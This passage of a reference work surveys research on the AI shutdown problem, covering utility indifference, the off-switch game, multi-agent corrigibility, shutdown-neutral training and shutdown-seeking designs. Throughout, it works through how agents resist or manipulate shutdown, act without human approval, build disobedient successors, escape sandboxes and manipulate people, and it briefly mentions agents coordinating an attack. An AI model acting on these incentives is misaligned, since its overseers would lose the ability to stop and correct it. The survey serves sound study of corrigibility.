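Without compensation, the agent cares what happens after a press. If there is a 10% chance of one, the first successor is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1000) = −91 on average, and the second is worth 0.9 × 9.99 = 8.991, so the agent builds the second. But it would also give up 0.5 to make sure nobody pressed the button, because 9.99 − 0.5 = 9.49, which is more than 8.991. With a press ruled out, it would no longer need an obedient successor and could get 9.5 by building the first one instead. So compensation removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, but it also removes its reason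 to build successors that respond to the button.

### Can the fourth requirement be repaired?

Soares and colleagues think this problem is hard to fix because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly as if it cared only about its task until someone presses the button can't use any resources beforehand to make its successors obedient. If it should use some, someone has to decide how many. Setting no limit is a bad answer, since the agent might use up valuable resources checking again and again that it could still shut down. Armstrong's version of the technique avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

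Successors are also hard to define. Suppose an agent with a budget hires a company to finish its project, under a contract that nobody can cancel. The agent has created no new AI, but pressing the button no longer ends the work. A scheduled task or a payment to a human assistant could have the same effect. A rule about "new agents" would miss these cases, and a rule against any action with lasting effects would make the agent useless.

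The compensated agent has another fault, which may be easier to correct. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task score with no press is 10, and f gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, since the agent acts as though arranging to be shut down after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. They suggest that reasoning differently about what would happen if nobody pressed the button might solve the problem.

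### What counts as shutting down?

All of this assumes that the programmers can write U_S, the rule that rewards a proper shutdown. Soares and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer and has done little in the outside world can save its state to disk and turn off the power. But if an agent is halfway through constructing a building, it may endanger people nearby by suddenly giving up control of its heavy machinery. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

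The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic shows the danger of the first policy, since shutting down the engine eventually released the brakes. The second policy is also risky because an agent allowed to keep working while it tidies up has an excuse to carry on. As a compromise, people might approve a shutdown plan before the project starts and limit how long the shutdown may take. This would work better for a building site than for an agent with a thousand unrelated tasks.

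Soares and colleagues use the button as a small test case, and don't propose giving real agents these utility functions. They conclude that no proposal they examined meets all five requirements. Their results apply to agents that maximise a utility function exactly, which today's language models may not do. But a language model could fail in a similar way if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks and for stopping when told to, and the reward didn't depend on what it had set up before stopping.

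### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to want the off-switch to work. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
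- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the human knows U and always chooses the better outcome. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. The robot gains E[max(−U, 0)] over acting at once, which is the average harm the human prevents, and E[max(U, 0)] over switching itself off, which is the average benefit the human allows. Its incentive to wait is the smaller of these two gains, because waiting has to beat the better alternative. Neither gain can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

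This holds even for a confident robot. If it believes there is a 90% chance that U is +10 and a 10% chance that U is −20, acting at once is worth 7 on average and waiting is worth 9. The robot leaves the switch alone because, in this model, a press shows that the action is bad. It would learn nothing about the action from being disabled by lightning.

The result depends heavily on the human's judgement. If the human in this example still caught every harmful action but wrongly stopped a quarter of the good ones, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75, and the robot would do better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right to act without waiting for a human. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

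They also examine a human whose mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

When σ and β both equal 1, the robot waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts at once if μ is higher and switches itself off if μ is lower. If σ doubles, the limits move out to −2 and 2, so a less certain robot waits over a much wider range of μ.

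A robot with too much confidence is hard to correct, but a designer can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with too little confidence produces less value for its user, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

The robot may also become confident by learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result that private information can lead even agents that share the human's goals to resist shutdown. For instance, such a robot might have seen a test result that the human has not, and so might expect the human to stop a good action by mistake.

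Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper worry about relying on uncertainty. Suppose that programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent is uncertain about what works, so it will carefully study whether opiates or stimulants are better. But it will still resist when the programmers try to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because their mistake was in the instruction, which the agent does not doubt. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem only because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that its uncertainty is about the right thing.

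### If someone else carries out the action

The off-switch game also assumes that a stopped action stays stopped. It covers a single decision with one robot, so it has no successors. For this reason, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) omits the requirement about successors from its one-step version and addresses it in a multi-step model.

The following extension is this reference's own illustration and comes from no source. Suppose that after the human switches the robot off, someone or something else carries out the same action with probability q. It could be a copy, a successor or a competitor. Compared with a robot that would otherwise act at once, the off-switch is then worth

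(1 − q) × E[max(−U, 0)]

Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20. Without the switch, the harmful case contributes −10 to the expected value. With the switch, the human stops the robot in that case, but the harm still happens with probability q, so the contribution is −10q. The switch raises the expected value by 10 when q = 0, by 2 when q = 0.8, and by nothing when q = 1.

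This calculation assumes that:

- the human knows U and stops the robot exactly when the action would do harm;
- asking the human costs nothing;
- the action happens at most once, and does the same harm wherever it happens;
- q does not depend on how harmful the action is;
- there is only one decision, so nobody learns from the stop.

The robot could also switch itself off, which in this example is better than acting at once. When q = 0, waiting is better than switching itself off by 5. If the action is just as likely to happen elsewhere after the robot switches itself off, the advantage of waiting shrinks to 5(1 − q).

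Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. If a stopped action does only half as much harm elsewhere, perhaps because the successor reaches fewer people, the factor becomes 1 − q/2. With q = 0.8, the switch is worth 6 rather than 2. If q varies with the action, only its value for harmful actions matters, because the human allows the others. That value is probably high for a profitable fraud, which many people would like to commit, and close to zero for an accident that nobody wants to repeat.

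Any loss from asking the human matters more, because it can change what the robot does. The earlier robot, which is 90% sure its action is good, gains 2(1 − q) by waiting for the human instead of acting at once. If the time lost by asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the robot does better by bypassing the human whenever q is above 0.75. The robot's only goal is what is best for the human, but it ignores the switch because the switch would prevent so little harm. A ready supply of successors can therefore weaken both the effect of a stop and an agent's reason to accept it.

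### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

In that extension q is a fixed number, but anyone else who might act is often making the same calculation. Agrawal and colleagues study this by putting several agents in the off-switch game at once. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait for human approval when all the others are switched off. They find that a group of individually corrigible agents can still be incorrigible.

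Their example is a crisis between two countries, each with an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. Both systems detect a serious weakness in the world's undersea cable network. Each can act at once, wait for its government's approval, or switch itself off. The first number in each cell is the value to the first system, and the second is the value to the second system.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
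|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. The second does the same when the first is off, so both are individually corrigible. If both are running and both wait, their governments can coordinate and each system gets 6. But if each expects the other to act, it expects 3 from acting and only 2 from waiting, so both act. Both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither system can do better by changing its choice alone.

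The outcome therefore depends on what each system expects the other to do. If the first thinks the second will act with probability p, acting is worth 4 − p on average and waiting 6 − 4p, so acting is better whenever p is above two-thirds. This resembles the second game between AI laboratories described earlier, in which each would pause if it had good enough evidence that its rival would too.

Agrawal and colleagues count a group as incorrigible if it has even one equilibrium in which some agent strictly prefers not to wait. That is a demanding standard for corrigibility, since the two systems might well settle on waiting. Agrawal and colleagues also chose the payoffs to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how common it is.

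Their theorems give a better idea of when to expect trouble. In them, all the agents and the human receive the same payoff, so there is no rivalry, though the agents may have different beliefs about what it will be. If the effects of the agents' actions add up, individual corrigibility is enough for any number of agents, because each agent's reasons for waiting are the same whatever the others do.

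The result can fail if the actions interact even slightly. An agent with σ and β equal to 1 waits as long as the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it waits if that value is 0.4. But if the action is worth an extra 0.15 when another agent also acts, and the other agent does act, the expected value rises to 0.55 and the first agent acts without asking. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the case in which effects simply add up is "knife-edge rather than robust".

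When agents share a network, a budget or a task, the effects of their actions probably rarely add up exactly, so an operator would have to test the agents together and check what each one's action adds when the others have already acted. Designers could also divide the work so that agents' actions affect each other less, though that would lose some of the benefit of using a team.

Agrawal and colleagues mostly analyse two agents that choose once, at the same time, with fixed beliefs and no way to communicate. Communication could help. If two governments could each verify that the other's system was waiting, p would fall and both systems would have a reason to wait. But communication could also do harm, as it did when the agents inside OpenAI's network used their message board to organise an attack.

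## Agents made neutral about shutdown or made to seek it

The off-switch game gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown, but that reason weakens if someone else will continue the same activity anyway. Other proposals change the agent's preferences about shutdown, so that it doesn't care when it shuts down or wants to shut down more than anything else. Either kind of agent could still leave something running after it shuts down.

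### Why useful agents usually care about the button

Thornley's result about shutdown buttons, described earlier, is the first of three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024). According to this theorem, an agent acts on any preference it has about whether the button is pressed. The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. According to the third, an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will make greater ones.

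The second theorem depends on *complete* preferences, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Suppose an agent prefers a long life in which it makes $2 to one in which it makes $1. If it finds the $1 life exactly as good as some short life, it must prefer the $2 life to the short one. If it instead finds the $2 life exactly as good as the short one, it must prefer the short life to the $1 life. At most one of the long lives can be exactly as good as the short one, so the agent will usually have a reason either to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

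People's preferences are sometimes *incomplete*, meaning they have gaps. Someone may be unable to choose between careers as an accountant and a clown, and raising the clown's salary by a dollar would not settle it.

### Thornley's neutral agent

In an essay also called *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes building such gaps into AI agents. A *trajectory* is one possible course of the agent's operation, from its first action to its shutdown. The agent would have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, however much money it made in either. It could still prefer making $2 to making $1 in trajectories of the same length, which would make it useful.

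An agent in the real world rarely knows when it will shut down, so Thornley adds a rule for choosing under uncertainty. One option *timestep-dominates* another if it does at least as well on average for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one. The agent must prefer the option that dominates.

In Thornley's example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. Blocking costs the agent $1 but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

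| | Leave the button | Block the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Money made if shutdown is early | $1 | $0 |
| Money made if shutdown is late | $3 | $2 |
| Average | $1.20 | $1.80 |

An agent that maximises its average earnings blocks the button. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each shutdown time is and compares the options separately for each one. Leaving the button alone earns $1 more in both cases, so it does that. Thornley argues that this generalises, because resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or compute that the agent could have spent on its goal. The argument doesn't cover accidents. An agent might build a lemonade stand on top of its shutdown button because that is the best place to sell lemonade.

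The rule also makes the agent reckless. It will steal $2 rather than earn $1 honestly, even if stealing makes an early shutdown almost certain, because stealing gets it $1 more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley replies that any agent that accepts shutdown must be reckless in this way. The choice between disabling the button and getting on with the job can involve exactly the same sums of money and chances of shutdown as the choice between working honestly and stealing. If an agent decides only by those numbers and refuses to steal, it will also disable the button.

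If an agent steals, its operators can at least shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This works reasonably well for harms that people can discover and repair, but poorly for harms an agent can cause in one short period of activity.

### What the training experiments found

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents to be neutral about shutdown in small games on a grid. In each game, an agent collects coins until it shuts down, and it can delay the shutdown by stepping on a button. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and a language model.

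The agent plays the same game many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a life of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in eight of the first ten rounds. In round 11, the long one earns 0.9³, or 73%, of the basic reward c/m, while the short one earns 0.9⁻³, or 137%. The agent can't remember its choices, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to pick each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

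Cullen and colleagues scored agents on "usefulness", the share of the available coins they collected in a life of the chosen length, and "neutrality", how evenly they randomised between lengths. In games they had not seen, two kinds of neural-network agent scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. An agent choosing between two lengths would score 0.75 for neutrality if it picked one of them about 79% of the time, so these agents still noticeably favoured one length. They scored 11% and 18% higher for usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because randomising stopped them from learning the training games too narrowly. The language model, which answered multiple-choice questions about similar games, scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

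To be safe, an agent that chooses at random must also refuse to give anything up for a longer or shorter life. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, in situations unlike their training. Training cut the average probability that they would give something up to influence shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. The method clearly has some effect beyond the games, but an agent that gives something up to influence its shutdown a quarter of the time is not yet safe to rely on.

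Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and makes a second coin reachable. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because each life is scored only against others of the same length. Even if the longer life offered a thousand coins, the neutral agent would give them up half the time. Thorstad compares this to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would rather have the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that refusing makes jail more likely.

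Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one. Scoring agents on total coins would reward the preference for longer life that their training is meant to remove. Thornley also shows that neutral agents need not be short-sighted. If an agent can have $1 now or $10 at every later step, neither option timestep-dominates the other, so a further rule can make it invest. Neutrality therefore makes agents less useful mainly on tasks in which the best plan is for the agent itself to keep running longer.

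### Whose length counts?

These proposals concern how long the agent itself runs. Thornley distinguishes an agent that shuts down when people want it to from a corrigible agent, which must also meet the 2015 requirement about successors. Thornley lists successors among the issues still to address.

Thornley suggests training the agent not to care about anything that happens after it shuts down. A successor that ignores the shutdown button behaves differently from an obedient one only once people want to stop it, and by then the agent itself will soon be off. The agent would therefore have little reason to prefer the disobedient successor. Thornley would also train the agent to want obedient successors for their own sake, and expects this to be easier with an agent that is neutral about shutdown than with one that wants to make as much money as possible. Thornley is uncertain about much of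 this argument.

An example constructed for this reference shows why it matters whether an agent cares what happens after it shuts down. Suppose the agent can build a helper that obeys the shutdown button or one that ignores it. Both make the same amount of money before the agent shuts down, but the disobedient one makes another $5 afterwards. If the agent counts that $5, the disobedient helper is worth more no matter when the agent shuts down, so timestep dominance requires the agent to build it. If the agent doesn't count it, the two helpers are equally good unless one costs less to build, so the agent leaves obedience out if that saves even one cent. Soares and colleagues found the same fault in their agent that is compensated for shutting down. An agent that is neutral about shutdown therefore still needs a separate preference for obedient successors, strong enough to outweigh the cost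 of making them obedient.

One could instead measure length from the agent's start until the last of its successors stops. The agent would then have no reason to use extra resources to keep a helper running. But someone would still have to decide what counts as a successor, and the agent would still choose a disobedient helper if that took fewer resources.

Exact copies are less worrying because they inherit the agent's neutrality. Removing that neutrality from a copy without damaging its abilities would probably take deliberate retraining. Still, if a neutral agent has made a thousand copies of itself to finish its work faster, switching off the original leaves the copies running. Agents in the coin games cannot build anything, so the games provide no evidence on these points.

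### An agent in two halves

John Wentworth and David Lorell included successors in the problem from the start. They wanted an agent that responds to its shutdown button, doesn't manipulate the button, and wants any child agents it creates to do the same, as well as those agents' children and so on.

One proposal divides the agent into two parts, each of which can veto any plan. One part pursues the ordinary task and plans as though nobody will press the shutdown button, whatever anyone does. The other pursues proper shutdown and plans as though somebody will press it, whatever anyone does. Neither part has a reason to tamper with the button, because each plans as though nothing can change whether it is pressed.

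Suppose the agent wants to build a child. The second part expects a press, so it vetoes a child that would ignore one. The first part expects no press, so it vetoes a child that would shut down without one. Both parts accept a child that responds to the real button. If the child has the same two-part structure, the same vetoes will apply to it and to its own children. This design avoids the compensated agent's fault because one part counts the full loss after a press and can veto the child.

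The main objection is that the agent acts on beliefs it has good reason to think are false, because it plans as though the button's state did not depend on what people do to it. A better-informed agent could win money from this agent by betting that the button tends to go down when someone reaches for it. Soares and colleagues had objected to Armstrong's method on similar grounds. A safety proposal can still work if the agent makes some bad bets, but nobody knows how many a capable agent would make in practice, or how to train a model to plan this way without distorting its other beliefs.

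The second part might also use its veto to block any long-term investment, because it always expects a shutdown before the investment pays off. Each part has a reason to get rid of the other. The designers would have to choose what the agent does when the two disagree, and that choice largely determines how much useful work the agent does.

### Agents that want to shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead proposes giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal, then placing obstacles between the AI and that goal. The operators might lock the shutdown button in a safe and give the AI access only after it has done enough useful work. The AI would do the work because that is the easiest way to get shut down.

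The obstacles also serve as a tripwire for dangerous new abilities. If developers worry about hacking, they can protect the safe with a code that only a skilled hacker could break. An AI that acquires that skill would use it to open the safe and shut down, rather than to attack anyone. If developers worry about the AI reaching the internet, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. Developers don't have to detect the new ability, because the AI has a reason to reveal it by shutting itself down.

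*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a similar idea in which the AI's primary goal is to shut down and its second is to be helpful if it can't. The AI sits inside two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability approaching a dangerous level would let the AI escape it and reach a simple, fast off-switch just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. A developer worried about manipulation, for example, could give the AI access to the switch if it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating the AI's actual users.

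Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI that seeks shutdown may manipulate people into stopping it, as Soares and colleagues had warned. For example, an AI meant to draw cute animals might produce disturbing pictures until someone turns it off. They suggest delaying shutdown when the AI misbehaves, for instance by reducing its computing power almost to nothing before switching it off. They also admit that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

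### Systems that outlast the AI

Wanting to shut down doesn't prevent an AI from leaving successors. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that must produce enough paperclips before its operators let it stop. It might build other AIs to help, and those might not want to shut down. They argue that the AI would face the same problem as human developers, which is that the AIs it builds might learn the wrong goal, so it would probably make them shutdown-seeking too.

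That answer seems too hopeful. The first AI needs its helpers to make paperclips until it has earned its shutdown. If it cares only about being shut down, it won't care what they do afterwards, and making them safe would only delay the shutdown. It would have a reason to make them safe only if they might misbehave early enough to interfere with its shutdown.

Conitzer describes a more direct danger, that before switching itself off, the AI might create other powerful systems to make sure it really has shut down. It might also delay shutting down while it changes the world to make success more certain. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI can't keep taking precautions once it is off, but it could take them beforehand, and a guardian system could continue them.

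Conitzer suggests asking for a quick and graceful shutdown, making the switch so reliable that precautions are unnecessary, and letting the AI reach the switch before it can build such systems. For the first remedy, someone must define "graceful", and current models do not always follow the highest-ranked instruction literally. An AI that has learned to finish every task might postpone shutdown until it has completed the secondary task.

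An AI that wants to shut down permanently has a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it, whereas one that wants only to shut down once does not. But Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI expecting to wake up again might set up defences before a temporary shutdown, so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. They also warn that an AI that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy every one of them, causing great harm to everyone else.

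### Restarting with a harder switch

If the design works and the AI switches itself off, its developers have lost a product but still have the weights. They could strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI. Conitzer writes that doing this immediately would make the initial failsafe "pointless", although a restart might be sensible if the developers first studied what had happened and learned something that justified it.

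This is also an explicit condition in Conitzer's sketch of a proof. The safety valve prevents dangerous AI if four things hold:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to reach the switch.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI goes straight to the switch and presses it.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

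If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds the dangerous AI, because a weaker one sets off the alarm first and everyone heeds it. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong. Only the fourth concerns what people do after the alarm, and no improvement to the AI can guarantee that it holds.

Goldstein and Robinson are less worried about trying again. They think that if an AI shuts down before doing any useful work, its environment needs a better design, and they count the chance to fail safely as a main benefit of the approach. The two views are compatible if the AI found a harmless shortcut, such as a puzzle with an easy answer, but they conflict if it reached the button because it had learned to hack. In that case, making the button harder to reach removes the early shutdown that served as a warning, while the AI can still hack.

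The risk adds up over repeated restarts. Suppose, for illustration, that each restart with a harder switch carries a 5% chance that the AI can now do serious harm before it can reach the switch. After ten restarts, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer whose rivals will not pause may be especially tempted to accept each small increase in risk. An ordinary restart can also come quickly, as when OpenAI's hacking tests resumed two days after the security response of 5 July 2026.

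Frequent restarts could also give an AI that wants to stay off more reason to delete its weights or leave a guardian behind, if it has learned that developers usually turn such systems back on. A credible promise not to restart the AI might therefore reduce both failures.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Does the agent resist? | Does it leave successors behind? | Do its operators keep it off? |
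|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley | Not if resisting has a cost and training has made it neutral | It may, and needs separate training to make them obedient | Not required; they can retrain it and try again |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Neither half has a reason to tamper with the button | It may, but should want them to obey the button too | Not addressed |
| Goldstein and Robinson | No, but it may resist losing its shutdown goal | It may build helpers to earn its shutdown | Not required; they can redesign its environment and try again |
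| Conitzer | No, if it pursues its primary goal as intended | It may build systems to make sure it stays off | Required, at least until they understand why it shut down |

Only Thornley's proposal has been tested in training experiments of the kind described here, and those mostly tested the first column. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal has the best answer to the second column, but it describes how an ideal agent would reason, not how to train one. In the third column, restarting is reasonable if retraining has fixed the mistake, but dangerous if there was a warning that nobody has understood. People who want the AI back in service are badly placed to judge which has happened, so it would be safer if someone who doesn't profit from a restart made the decision.
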